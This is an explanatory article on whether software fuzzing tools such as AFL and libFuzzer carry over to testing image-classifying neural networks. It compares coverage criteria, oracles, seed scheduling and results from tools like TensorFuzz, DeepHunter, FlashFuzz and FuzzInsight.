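# Whether software fuzzing frameworks are relevant for testing image-based neural networks

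## How software fuzzing works and how image networks differ

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating inputs, running a program on each one, often hundreds of times a second, and saving the inputs that make the program fail. The first fuzzers, more than thirty years ago, used random data as inputs and looked for crashes. Fuzzers are now standard tools for developers and security testers. In *LibAFL*, Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2022) report that fuzzers have found thousands of bugs through OSS-Fuzz, a large project that fuzzes open-source software.

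Since 2018, researchers have built similar tools for neural networks that take images, such as those that label photographs or steer a car from a camera's view. The rules of these networks come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Fuzzing was designed for handwritten code, so it isn't obvious that it should carry over to these networks, and how well it does depends on the part of the fuzzer.

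### The loop of a software fuzzer

The best-known software fuzzers are AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), its community-maintained successor AFL++, and libFuzzer, which comes with the Clang compiler. All three are coverage-guided, meaning they measure which parts of the program each input reaches and use that to decide what to try next.

A very small program is enough to show why this helps. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation contains a toy function that crashes when its input begins with certain letters. Cut down to two branches, it looks like this:

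```
if the first byte is 'H':
    if the second byte is 'I':
        crash
```

Two bytes can take 65,536 combinations and only one of them causes the crash, so a tool that guesses blindly needs about 65,536 tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer goes about it differently:

1. It chooses a *seed*, an input from its stored collection (the corpus). Say the corpus holds only "AB".
2. It makes a *mutation*, a small random change to the bytes of the seed.
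3. It runs the program on the result and records which code the run reached.
4. If the program crashed, it saves the input for a person to look at.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, it adds the input to the corpus as a new seed. Otherwise it throws the input away. Then it starts again.

Nearly all mutants of "AB" fail the first test, and the fuzzer discards them. Eventually one mutation changes the A to an H. The fuzzer keeps "HB", even though it doesn't crash the program, because it passes the first test and reaches the second, which no earlier input had done. Now only one more byte has to be right. If each mutation sets one of the two bytes to a random value, and the fuzzer always mutates its newest seed, each stage takes about 512 tries, or roughly a thousand in all. LLVM's own version has a third test, for an exclamation mark, so a random guess has about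 a one in 16.8 million chance of passing all three. In the documentation's sample log, the last numbered line before the crash is run 1,832.

Step 5 depends on a *coverage criterion*, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. AFL counts edges, which are jumps from one block of code to another. While compiling the program, it inserts a few instructions at each branch point that record, in a 64-kilobyte table, each edge the run crosses and roughly how many times. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* compares this with unguided fuzzing on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files. Starting from a dummy text file, unguided fuzzing reached 265 edges and AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of runs. The document is marked as rather outdated, and the comparison is a developer's test of his own tool on one program, so the tenfold gap is better read as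 an illustration than a general rate.

AFL++ flips bits, adds or subtracts small integers, overwrites bytes with values that often cause trouble (zero, or the largest integer that fits), deletes and duplicates blocks, and splices two inputs together. These mutations are crude and require no knowledge of what the file means, but AFL++ makes up for this with speed. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* recommends more than 500 runs a second and tells users to expect most jobs to last days or weeks.

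The *oracle* is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For AFL++, a failure is either a crash, in which the program receives a fatal signal from the operating system, or a hang, in which it exceeds a time limit. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to specify what the program should have produced, but people still have to check the failures it records. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), which ran AFL++ on command-line utilities, reports that a major difficulty was working out which of the recorded crashes and hangs could be reproduced.

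LibAFL, the newest of the tools here, is a kit for building fuzzers. Fioraldi and colleagues wrote it because existing tools were hard to alter. AFL++, for instance, represents every input as an array of bytes, so engineers need workarounds to test inputs with a different structure. LibAFL splits a fuzzer into nine parts that engineers can replace individually, including the input, the corpus, the mutator and the feedback that determines whether a run was interesting. Fioraldi and colleagues also define fuzzing more broadly, as repeatedly feeding machine-generated inputs to a system to find those that "satisfy certain objectives", of which causing a crash is only one. A tool that searches for photographs that a network misclassifies fits this definition, but it could still be a poor way to find them.

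### What an image network computes

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28-by-28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit, for example, is 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. An image classifier takes this list and returns a score for each label it has learned, so a digit classifier returns ten scores. Its answer is the label with the highest score.

Between input and output lie layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

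output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The output goes to neurons in the next layer. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes how early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, while later ones combine these into noses, wheels or headlights. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later layers. Different images activate different sets of neurons, which is a little like a program taking different branches for different inputs.

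A *policy* is a network that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Like a classifier, it may take an image as input, but its output is a steering angle or a joystick move. One of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested was built for Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform. It correctly output a left turn for a picture of a bend, but output a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same picture.

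### Where the loop stops working

If an engineer replaces the toy program with a classifier and starts AFL, the loop still runs, but mutation, coverage and the oracle no longer serve their purpose.

**Random byte changes mostly produce meaningless images.** If the seed is a compressed file such as a JPEG, changing a byte will often garble part of the picture or make the decoder reject the file. If the fuzzer works on raw pixels, changing one byte alters only one pixel and barely affects the image, but deleting a block of bytes leaves an array of the wrong size. Because the fuzzer keeps mutating the inputs it saves, the altered pixels also accumulate until the picture is just noise.

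A fuzzer can produce a valid image file that shows nothing recognizable. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), by AFL's creator, describes running AFL on a JPEG decoder, starting from a text file containing only "hello". The decoder rejected the file, but changing the first byte to the one that opens every JPEG sent the program down a slightly different path, so AFL kept that version. The same thing happened with the second byte, and then with one internal structure after another. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had made its first complete image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. Such a strip is very useful for testing a decoder because it exercises the decoding code, but it reveals little about a classifier because it has no correct label to compare with the network's output.

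An image network runs the same lines of code and takes the same branches whether it is given a picture of a cat or a picture of a lorry. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why. A basic network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The software that carries these out does contain branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes, and hardly any depend on the brightness of a pixel.

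Numerical libraries often compute the "replace a negative total with zero" step without a branch that coverage could detect. Even where they do branch, the same few instructions serve thousands of neurons, so the first image will almost certainly trigger both outcomes and leave nothing new to find. Pei and colleagues found that for most of their networks a single random input already ran all of the code. The fuzzer then has no "HB" to keep. Each later image looks like a repeat, so step 5 discards it and the search falls back to blind guessing.

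Odena and Goodfellow conclude that a tool such as AFL "may not find interesting behaviors" of a network. Designers of network fuzzers responded by measuring neuron activity instead of code execution. The simplest such measure is *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a set threshold.

**A wrong label doesn't cause a crash.** A classifier that calls a cat a lorry still finishes normally and returns a well-formed answer, as the DAVE-2 network did when it steered towards the guardrail. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an inference error as a deviation between the model's output and the expected result for a given input. Somebody has to supply that expected result, and paying people to label millions of generated images would defeat the purpose of an automatic tool. A few failures are obvious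 without a correct answer to compare against, such as a calculation that ends in "not a number", but ordinary mistakes aren't.

Fuzzers for image networks usually take the expected label from the seed image. The fuzzer starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and changes it in a way that should preserve its meaning. If the network's label changes, the fuzzer records a failure. *DLFuzz* (2018) applies this rule. The rule depends on *semantic preservation*, which means that a person would give the mutated image the same label as the original.

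With image networks, the oracle depends on the mutations, unlike in ordinary fuzzing. A crash is a failure however much the fuzzer has altered the input file. But when a classifier changes its answer on an altered digit, the network may be at fault, or the mutation may have turned a 3 into an 8. This difficulty also limits how long the fuzzer can keep mutating one seed. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021), whose *CoCoFuzzing* tool tests networks that read program code rather than images, note that a software fuzzer can generate thousands of mutants from one seed. They let at most three mutations accumulate on each seed program, largely to keep the programs natural.

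When testing image networks, strictly limiting how many pixels may change, or by how much, makes a reported failure easier to believe. *FuzzInsight* (2026) points out that such limits may exclude changes in lighting, weather effects, motion blur and sensor noise, all of which a car's camera has to cope with. Looser limits allow these realistic conditions to be tested but also produce more failures that may not be real.

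### Three senses of "relevant"

In 2018, Odena and Goodfellow, both then at Google Brain, asked in print whether fuzzing could work on neural networks. They considered the question natural because fuzzing had found so many defects in ordinary software, and claimed to be the first to explore it "as far as we know". DLFuzz followed within months, as did *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the preprint behind the tool DeepHunter. Peer-reviewed papers on the two main tools, *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues) and *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues), appeared in 2019. Pei and colleagues had introduced neuron coverage in 2017, but they searched for failures by calculating which pixel changes would help, rather than by making random changes and checking the results, as a fuzzer does.

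Software fuzzing could be relevant to these networks in at least three senses, and showing that it is relevant in one doesn't show that it is relevant in the others.

Relevance could mean that the tool works unmodified, so an engineer can run AFL or libFuzzer on a network and learn something useful. The mismatches above are strong reasons to doubt this if the aim is to find wrong labels. They matter much less if the aim is to find bugs in the software around the network, such as an image decoder, because AFL works well on ordinary programs like that.

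Relevance could also mean that the fuzzing loop works once its parts are replaced, with image changes instead of byte changes, neurons instead of edges and a changed label instead of a crash. Researchers are still building on this analogy. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps any input that activates a neuron for the first time, and compares this to a software fuzzer's rule of keeping any input that reaches a new edge. But a new edge means that the program did something it hadn't done before, which might lead to a bug. Researchers need to test whether a newly active neuron means anything similar.

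Fuzzing frameworks are relevant in the most demanding sense if the adapted tool beats simpler testing, such as applying the same image changes at random and ignoring coverage. Xie and colleagues report that DeepHunter significantly outperforms TensorFuzz and an earlier tool, DeepTest, both in coverage and in the number and variety of defects found. This is good evidence that DeepHunter is the better tool of its kind, but because the other two also use coverage, the comparison alone can't show that DeepHunter finds more defects than a script that randomly rotates and blurs photographs.

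## What unmodified software fuzzers can test

Apart from its weights, an image-based neural network depends on ordinary code that a software fuzzer can test. When a phone labels a photograph, for example, a decoder first unpacks the JPEG into an array of pixel values. A deep learning library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow then multiplies those values by the network's weights, layer by layer. Often a compiler has already translated the network into faster machine code for the phone's chip.

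Fuzzers routinely target image decoders. *Not all bytes are equal* (2017) compares plain AFL with a version in which a neural network suggests which bytes to mutate, using parsers for PNG images, PDF documents, XML files and ELF, the format of Linux programs. The suggestions helped AFL reach significantly more of the PNG parser's code, although the paper claims a significant rise in crashes only for the ELF and XML parsers. Decoder bugs matter to anyone who runs a classifier on strangers' pictures, because a malformed file can trigger them regardless of what the classifier has learned.

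### libFuzzer on PyTorch and TensorFlow

Deep learning libraries are harder to fuzz. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) ran libFuzzer on PyTorch and TensorFlow one function at a time to test the kernels, the C++ routines that do the arithmetic.

libFuzzer produces strings of bytes, but these functions expect tensors, which are arrays with a number type, a number of dimensions and a size along each dimension. Each function therefore needs a test harness, a short program that turns the bytes into suitable inputs, calls the function and checks what happens. Qin and colleagues needed well over a thousand harnesses, so they built a tool, FlashFuzz, that has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) write them. FlashFuzz gives the model the function's documentation, a template and some helper code for building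 tensors. If the harness doesn't compile, or doesn't call the right function, FlashFuzz describes the problem to the model and asks again.

PyTorch's `fmod` function, which computes remainders, shows how a harness reads the bytes:

1. The first byte sets the number type. A value of 19 leaves 7 when divided by 12, and type 7 is a 32-bit decimal number.
2. The second byte sets the number of dimensions. A value of 10 leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the tensor has two dimensions.
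3. The next eight bytes set the size of each dimension, here 3 by 4.
4. The remaining bytes supply the twelve numbers.

If libFuzzer changes the second byte from 10 to 11, the harness builds a three-dimensional tensor instead. Almost any string of bytes now produces a tensor, so libFuzzer can keep making crude byte mutations. Some harnesses also enforce rules that link one input to another. For example, a convolution slides a small filter across an image, and the filter must have as many colour channels as the image, so the harness copies the image's channel count to the filter instead of reading the filter's count from the bytes.

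Qin and colleagues capped each input at 128 bytes to keep the fuzzer fast. An input can therefore hold at most 32 four-byte numbers, while even a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has 784 pixels. The harness fills in any missing values with ones. The tests therefore exercise the library's arithmetic on tiny arrays rather than on data resembling a photograph.

FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Qin and colleagues compared libFuzzer, running these harnesses, with three tools built for these libraries. ACETest works out valid inputs from the library's error checks, PathFinder infers which conditions lead to which path through the code, and TitanFuzz uses a language model to write test programs. Each tool had ten minutes per function. In the table, each pair of figures gives the other tool's result first and libFuzzer's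 second. Each row covers only the functions that both tools support.

| Library | Rival | Inputs generated (millions) | Valid inputs | Unique crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | ACETest | 9.3 / 158.0 | 53% / 66% | 0 / 5 |
| PyTorch | PathFinder | 58.3 / 270.1 | 62% / 63% | 0 / 5 |
| PyTorch | TitanFuzz | 0.2 / 244.4 | 61% / 66% | 1 / 17 |
| TensorFlow | ACETest | 38.5 / 39.0 | 39% / 95% | 3 / 21 |
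| TensorFlow | PathFinder | 20.4 / 34.7 | 18% / 95% | 5 / 16 |
| TensorFlow | TitanFuzz | 0.1 / 59.3 | 54% / 92% | 13 / 25 |

libFuzzer found more crashes in every comparison. Its speed varied more. On the PyTorch functions it shared with TitanFuzz, it generated 1,182 times as many inputs, or roughly 870 a second, which is comfortably above the 500 a second that AFL++'s guide recommends. Against ACETest on TensorFlow, it was hardly faster at all, but far more of its inputs were valid.

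The coverage result is less clear. Qin and colleagues counted the branches that each tool reached in the kernels, and report that libFuzzer's coverage was "101.13%-212.88% higher" than its rivals', which would mean it at least doubled every rival's coverage. But they also describe its lead over TitanFuzz on TensorFlow as marginal throughout, and its lead over ACETest there as marginal after three minutes. Neither lead would be marginal if libFuzzer had doubled its rivals' coverage, so the lower figure may mean 101% *of* a rival's coverage, which would be about 1% more.

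It's also unclear how much of libFuzzer's success comes from coverage guidance. Qin and colleagues tested 100 functions from each library and found that removing the helper code from the harness-writing prompt cut the number of crashes from nine to none on TensorFlow and from two to none on PyTorch. They didn't run the same harnesses without coverage guidance, so good harnesses and speed could account for much of the advantage.

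libFuzzer found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow, in longer runs of eight hours per function on the latest versions of both libraries. Developers had confirmed all but one and fixed eight. One bug was in PyTorch's `combinations` function, which should return 184,756 combinations when choosing ten items from eleven with repeats allowed and order ignored. It built all 11¹⁰ ordered selections, about 26 billion, before discarding the surplus, so it used up memory and hung.

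Fourteen of the 42 bugs were differences in behaviour between the computer's main processor (CPU) and its graphics processor (GPU). The harnesses ran each function on both and flagged cases where the outputs differed by more than a set tolerance or only one processor produced an error. TensorFlow's `BiasAdd`, which adds a constant to each channel, crashed on the GPU for an input that the CPU accepted. Developers rejected four of the PyTorch reports, either because the documentation allowed the behaviour or because they considered the difference between the processors acceptable. Even in ordinary code, when the oracle covers more than crashes, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes checking each potential bug.

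Fuzzing a compiler takes more adaptation because its input describes a whole network, and random byte changes would nearly always make that description invalid. *NeuRI* (2023) describes a purpose-built tool that generates valid networks instead. In four hours, the tool covered 10.8% of TensorFlow's compiler branches and 17.4% of PyTorch's. The paper describes this as respectable for such large programs, and compares it with the roughly 10% of code blocks that fuzzers for Linux commonly reach. Networks with only one operation covered less of PyTorch's code than larger ones did, because they contain no sequences of operations for the compiler to merge. A byte-level fuzzer would be unlikely to produce such a sequence by chance.

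### Code coverage and the trained network

A bug in a convolution routine could affect every network that uses it, so these tests are useful to people who build image classifiers. But the tests don't use trained weights, so they can't show that a particular classifier mislabels images.

Pei and colleagues found in 2017 that code coverage helps little with that second problem. They gave ten randomly chosen test inputs to each of 15 networks, nine of which took images. The ten inputs ran 100% of the code for every network, so testing would have been complete if judged by code coverage alone. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeded 0.75 on at least one input, was far lower. It was 25.7% to 33.1% for the three networks that read handwritten digits, 2.5% to 3.9% for the three that steered a car, and 0.3% to 1.5% for the three that labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large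 public collection.

Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure of how thorough the tests are. But a measure that is hard to satisfy isn't necessarily informative, and their figures don't show that activating the remaining neurons would reveal any mistakes.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about AFL, because Pei and colleagues counted lines of Python, most of which just call compiled kernels. AFL would record jumps inside the compiled code, where a few more differences between images might appear. Odena and Goodfellow expected few such differences but didn't run AFL to check.

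### Networks compiled to plain C

A more direct test would be to translate a trained image network into plain C, which existing converters can do for small networks, and run AFL or libFuzzer on that code. Published attempts are hard to find. Researchers have tried a related tool, the software verifier, which analyses all possible inputs at once instead of trying them one at a time as a fuzzer does. It either proves that no input can break a stated rule or produces one that does.

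For an image classifier, the natural rule would be that small changes to a picture never change its label:

if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(c)

Here c is the original image, x is an altered version and ε is the largest change allowed. Specialised network verifiers can check rules like this on networks with more than a million neurons. However, they assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round after every step.

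Rounding can break properties that a function has in exact arithmetic. For example, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in their neurons, should never decrease as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that it does decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A tool that analyses the C code can catch this error, unlike one that assumes exact arithmetic.

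The verifiers have performed poorly on anything larger. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) contains 32 small networks in C and 607 rules about them and their components, each with a known correct verdict. Six leading verifiers were given 900 seconds per rule. All six returned many wrong verdicts relative to right ones, and about half of the undecided cases were timeouts on the larger networks.

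The 2025 study extended the collection to 912 rules and tested eight verifiers. On average, they judged 11% of the rules correctly and 3% incorrectly, and couldn't decide the rest. CBMC got the most right, 371, but also reported 121 bugs that didn't exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong. Of its later versions, the 2025 one got 231 right and ten wrong, and the 2026 one got 114 right and none wrong.

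Size explains much of the failure. The average verifier was right 42% of the time on single layers with two to ten inputs, but less than 10% of the time in every category of whole networks. In one family of artificial networks, ESBMC solved every case with five inputs and four cases with eight, but nothing larger. The collection also includes policies that balance a pole on a cart, fly an aircraft in formation or dock a spacecraft. These take four to eight numbers as input, not images, and only CBMC decided any of the rules about them, 80 out of 296. No network in the collection takes more than 144 inputs, so the verifiers weren't tested on anything as large as a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, which has 784 pixels.

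Size should be less of an obstacle for a fuzzer, which only has to run the network, not analyse it. An engineer could also add a line that crashes the program whenever the label differs from the seed's, so that the fuzzer can detect the change. To avoid meaningless images, the harness could use the fuzzer's bytes to set how the seed image is altered, such as its angle of rotation or change in brightness, much as FlashFuzz's harnesses use them to set the shape of a tensor. Coverage would probably still give libFuzzer little help in finding a changed label, because nearly every image would take the same path through the C code.

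## How the fuzzing loop was adapted to networks

Network fuzzers keep AFL's loop but change almost all the data it handles. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter store images instead of files, and they keep an altered image if it makes the network's neurons activate in a new way. The two tools differ most in how they choose the next image to alter.

### TensorFuzz's loop

TensorFuzz stays closer to the original. AFL feeds a program arbitrary bytes, but Odena and Goodfellow allow only images of the right size, with pixel values in the same range as the training data. The fuzzer picks a stored image, adds random noise to its pixels and runs the network. It then measures coverage from the outputs of some or all of the neurons, and reads any other values it needs to check for the type of failure the user is looking for.

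To check whether the altered image is new, TensorFuzz compares the neuron outputs for that image with the most similar set already stored. If the distance between the two sets exceeds a chosen threshold, it adds the image to the corpus. It puts images that cause a failure in a separate list.

Large sums on a graphics processor can differ slightly between runs, so the same image may appear to reach new coverage the second time. TensorFuzz does not correct for this and stores the image twice.

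### DeepHunter's loop

DeepHunter stores images in batches. For their experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 correctly classified images in ten batches of 100. The loop then runs as follows:

1. DeepHunter chooses a batch from the pool, favouring those it has rarely used.
2. It samples some of the images in that batch.
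3. It divides a fixed number of mutations among the sampled images.
4. It mutates each image its allotted number of times, for example by rotating or blurring it, and rejects any result that has changed too much to keep its meaning.
5. If the network gives a mutant a different label from the original image, DeepHunter records a failure and sets the mutant aside.
6. It gathers the remaining mutants into a new batch, runs the network on all of them at once and records what the neurons did.
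7. If the new batch reaches new coverage, DeepHunter adds it to the pool. Otherwise it throws the batch away.

AFL also keeps inputs that reach new coverage, stores failures separately and mutates some inputs more than others. The loop for networks adds batches and a check on whether a mutant still has the same meaning as the original input.

Networks are much faster to test in batches because a graphics processor can multiply the same weights by a hundred images in little more time than it needs for one. This works because every image goes through the same sequence of operations, which is also why AFL's coverage measure fails on networks. An ordinary program is harder to run in batches because its inputs soon take different branches.

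DeepHunter checks coverage for each batch of mutants as a whole. The drawback is that if one mutant reaches new coverage, DeepHunter keeps the entire batch, including any mutants that added no coverage.

### Dividing up the mutations

Software engineers call the division of mutations among seeds *power scheduling*. AFL favours inputs that run quickly and reach a lot of code. DeepHunter instead favours images that can still change a good deal before they break its limit on pixel changes. Xie and colleagues call this remaining room the mutation potential:

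mutation potential = β × 255 × (number of pixels) − (total change so far)

The largest value a pixel can have is 255, and β is a fraction that the user chooses. Suppose β is 0.2 and the image is a digit with 784 pixels. An unaltered image has a potential of 0.2 × 255 × 784, or 39,984. If an earlier mutation brightened every pixel by 20, it used up 15,680 of this, leaving 24,304. If DeepHunter split 100 mutations between the two images in proportion to their potential, the unaltered one would get 62 and the brightened one 38. This exact split is an illustration, because the preprint says only that images with more potential should get more mutations.

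This saves wasted effort. An image close to its limit will produce many mutants that DeepHunter has to reject, however often it tries.

### Deciding what to keep

A neuron's output can take a huge number of values, and nearly every new image produces values that no earlier image did. If each new value counted as new coverage, DeepHunter would keep almost every image. Xie and colleagues borrowed their solution from AFL, which deliberately keeps only rough edge counts, so a loop running 41 times instead of 40 doesn't count as new behaviour.

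DeepHunter divides each neuron's range into equal buckets and counts only the first value to land in each one. For example, if a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 10 and there are five buckets, an output of 5.1 doesn't count once an earlier image has produced 4.3, because both fall between 4 and 6. An output of 6.2 counts if it is the first to fall between 6 and 8.

Keeping mutants matters because it lets changes build up over several rounds. In one of the preprint's experiments, DeepHunter tested ResNet-20, a network trained on CIFAR-10, and used neuron coverage to decide which mutants to keep. After 24 batches it found no new coverage, so the pool stopped growing. Every later mutant was only one change away from a stored image, and under DeepHunter's conservative limits one change was rarely enough to cause a mistake. DeepHunter found no failures on this network under neuron coverage, but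 between 6,100 and 7,900 under each of five other coverage measures.

### Which image to mutate next

Software fuzzers often favour recent inputs. For example, in the toy program that crashes on "HI", mutating "HB" is far more promising than going back to "AB".

Odena and Goodfellow applied this idea to networks. They found that choosing stored images at random worked acceptably, but that favouring recent ones was faster. Under their 2018 rule, an image's chance of selection shrinks exponentially with its age. If the fuzzer adds one image per unit of time, the newest gets about 63% of the selections and the newest five get over 99%.

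Later studies describe a simpler version of TensorFuzz's rule. In *FuzzInsight*'s description, the fuzzer shortlists the five newest images and one drawn at random from the whole queue, then picks one of the six with equal probability. In a queue of 1,000, each of the five newest images has about a one in six chance of being picked, and each older image has a one in 6,000 chance.

DeepHunter favours batches that it has seldom used. Xie and colleagues give each batch this probability:

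P = 1 − f/g

Here f is the number of times DeepHunter has already fuzzed the batch and g is a constant. The probability never drops below a floor, so no batch disappears from the search altogether. With g set to 20 and a floor of 0.05, it falls like this:

| Times already fuzzed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

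These probabilities don't add up to one across the pool, so they are probably best read as the chance that DeepHunter accepts a batch when its turn comes. On that reading, DeepHunter would fuzz a batch 19 times in the batch's first 52 or so turns, and about once every 20 turns after that.

*Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the rules on LeNet-4, a small network that reads handwritten digits. With 500 starting images and 2,000 iterations under neuron coverage, DeepHunter's rule found 2,096 failures and choosing uniformly at random found 2,030. The rules from TensorFuzz and DeepTest, which both favour recent images, found only 680 and 677.

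Favouring recent images reduced the number of failures found by about two-thirds, while DeepHunter's formula found only 3% more than choosing at random. Xie and colleagues report one count per rule, so the 3% difference could easily be due to chance.

A plausible reason why favoring newer inputs would work badly here is that a newer image has often just been through more changes, which leaves less room for further ones. In the toy program, by contrast, a newer input has passed a test that older ones failed. This can't be the full explanation, because a later experiment with the same two rules had a different result.

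### Which images to start with

That experiment comes from *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Zhi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about the images a fuzzer starts with. Most earlier researchers had picked these images at random, but Zhi and colleagues tried choosing them deliberately in more than 14,000 test runs.

One of their methods starts the fuzzer with the images that the network classifies with the least confidence. It converts the network's scores for each image into probabilities and calculates the margin between the two highest. If a digit has a 50% probability of being a 3 and a 40% probability of being an 8, the margin is 10 points. If those probabilities are 97% and 1%, the margin is 96 points. The method chooses the images with the smallest margins because a small change is more likely to alter their predicted class.

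The table shows the average number of failures over five runs of 5,000 iterations, with both tools using neuron coverage and the same mutations. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. The fuzzers started with 500 images for SVHN and 200 for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | DeepHunter, random start | TensorFuzz, random start | DeepHunter, small margins | TensorFuzz, small margins |
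|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,424 | 2,960 | 8,455 | 5,780 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7,794 | 11,215 | 19,848 | 15,443 |
| SVHN | 4,863 | 3,763 | 19,590 | 13,893 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,325 | 14,777 | 20,387 | 17,710 |

TensorFuzz found more failures than DeepHunter on three of the four datasets when the starting images were random, contrary to the 2019 result. DeepHunter found more on all four when the starting images had small margins. When Zhi and colleagues replaced neuron coverage with a measure that divides each neuron's range into sections, DeepHunter found about two to six times as many failures as TensorFuzz, even from random starting images. They also note that TensorFuzz's results varied a great deal between runs.

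The 2019 finding therefore holds only under some conditions. For DeepHunter, changing the starting images multiplied the number of failures by two to four on every dataset, a larger and more consistent effect than switching to TensorFuzz's rule. Zhi and colleagues conclude that comparisons between tools should take the starting images into account.

Finding more failures isn't necessarily better, though. An image that the network already classifies with low confidence, such as a handwritten 3 with nearly closed loops, may also be ambiguous to people. A fuzzer that starts with many such images could report failures that are weak evidence of how the network handles clear ones.

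Zhi and colleagues also selected starting images for coverage, repeatedly adding the image that activated the most neurons, or reached the most sections, missed by the images already chosen. Software testers similarly cut a large corpus down to the smallest set of files that still reaches the same code. Selecting images this way raised DeepHunter's final coverage, measured by sections, from 70.3% to 80.1% on MNIST and from 72.3% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

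But the images that were best for coverage weren't the best for finding failures. On MNIST, with the same tool and measure, images chosen for coverage produced 1,767 failures, while small-margin images produced 6,883, with a final coverage of 61.8%. A mixed method, which picks some images for coverage and fills the remaining places with images likely to cause failures, reached 76.2% coverage and produced 3,748 failures. Random images did worse than the mixed set on both, with 70.3% coverage and 1,136 failures.

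### How many of the images a fuzzer uses

A fuzzer might find thousands of failures by altering the same few images repeatedly. *FuzzInsight* (October 2026) measures how narrow the search was by counting how many of the starting images led to at least one failure.

Its experiments began with every test image that the network classified correctly, instead of a small sample. This gave 9,860 images for MNIST, 24,166 for SVHN, 12,593 for GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 7,400 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Each run lasted 15,000 iterations. On average, TensorFuzz's rule used 6.99% of the images and DeepHunter's used 64.61%.

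DeepHunter's rule leaves out many images because it counts how often it has used each stored mutant, not each original image. If one original has produced 50 stored mutants, each starts with a selection probability of 1, so that original can take up much of the search.

*FuzzInsight* proposes a rule called Equalized Sampling, which keeps one count of mutations for each original image and its descendants. Once the count exceeds 100, the fuzzer skips them and moves on to the next image in the queue. This raised the average share to 77.58%.

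The share rose from 65.00% to 83.10% on GTSRB, but only from 48.10% to 48.82% on SVHN. *FuzzInsight* suggests that many of the SVHN images fail to trigger new coverage under any rule. A simpler explanation may be the number of iterations, since 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 SVHN images if each iteration selects one image.

The measure also counts an image as used only if it led to a failure. A fuzzer could mutate a clear digit many times without causing a failure, and that digit would count as unused. A low share of used images may therefore mean that the fuzzer neglected many images, or that the network classified their mutated versions correctly.

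Using more images helped more in some comparisons than in others. *FuzzInsight* measures this by retraining each network on the failures and testing it on other altered images. The networks retrained on TensorFuzz's failures consistently improved the least, which suggests that using only 7% of the images hurt its results. Equalized Sampling, which spreads the search further than DeepHunter's rule does, had a clear benefit only on CIFAR-100, where it beat that rule by 6.65 percentage points. It was marginally ahead on MNIST and GTSRB and slightly behind on SVHN.

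### Running the whole loop in batches

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter run the network on many images at once, but other parts of the loop can still slow them down. TensorFuzz, for instance, checks each image's coverage separately. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026) describes a fuzzer that runs every step in batches, from choosing seeds to updating coverage.

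The fuzzer stacks its seeds into a single array and stores each pixel's lowest and highest allowed values in two more arrays of the same shape. It then adds a fixed layer before the network and another after it. The first resets any out-of-range pixel to its nearest limit, and the second compares each predicted label with the correct one. A single run of the extended network therefore applies the limits, classifies every image and flags the failures.

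The fuzzer also scales each pixel's mutation step to the amount that pixel may vary. With a scale factor of 0.1, a pixel that may vary by 40 moves in steps of 4, and a pixel that may vary by 10 moves in steps of 1. A simpler version uses one step size for all pixels, based on the average range. In the main experiment, the fuzzer found only 2% to 9% more failures with individual step sizes than with the simpler version, so nearly all of the improvement came from batching.

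The paper compares this batched fuzzer with one that handles a single image at a time. The batched fuzzer had 60 seconds for all of a network's seeds, while the other had 60 seconds for each seed.

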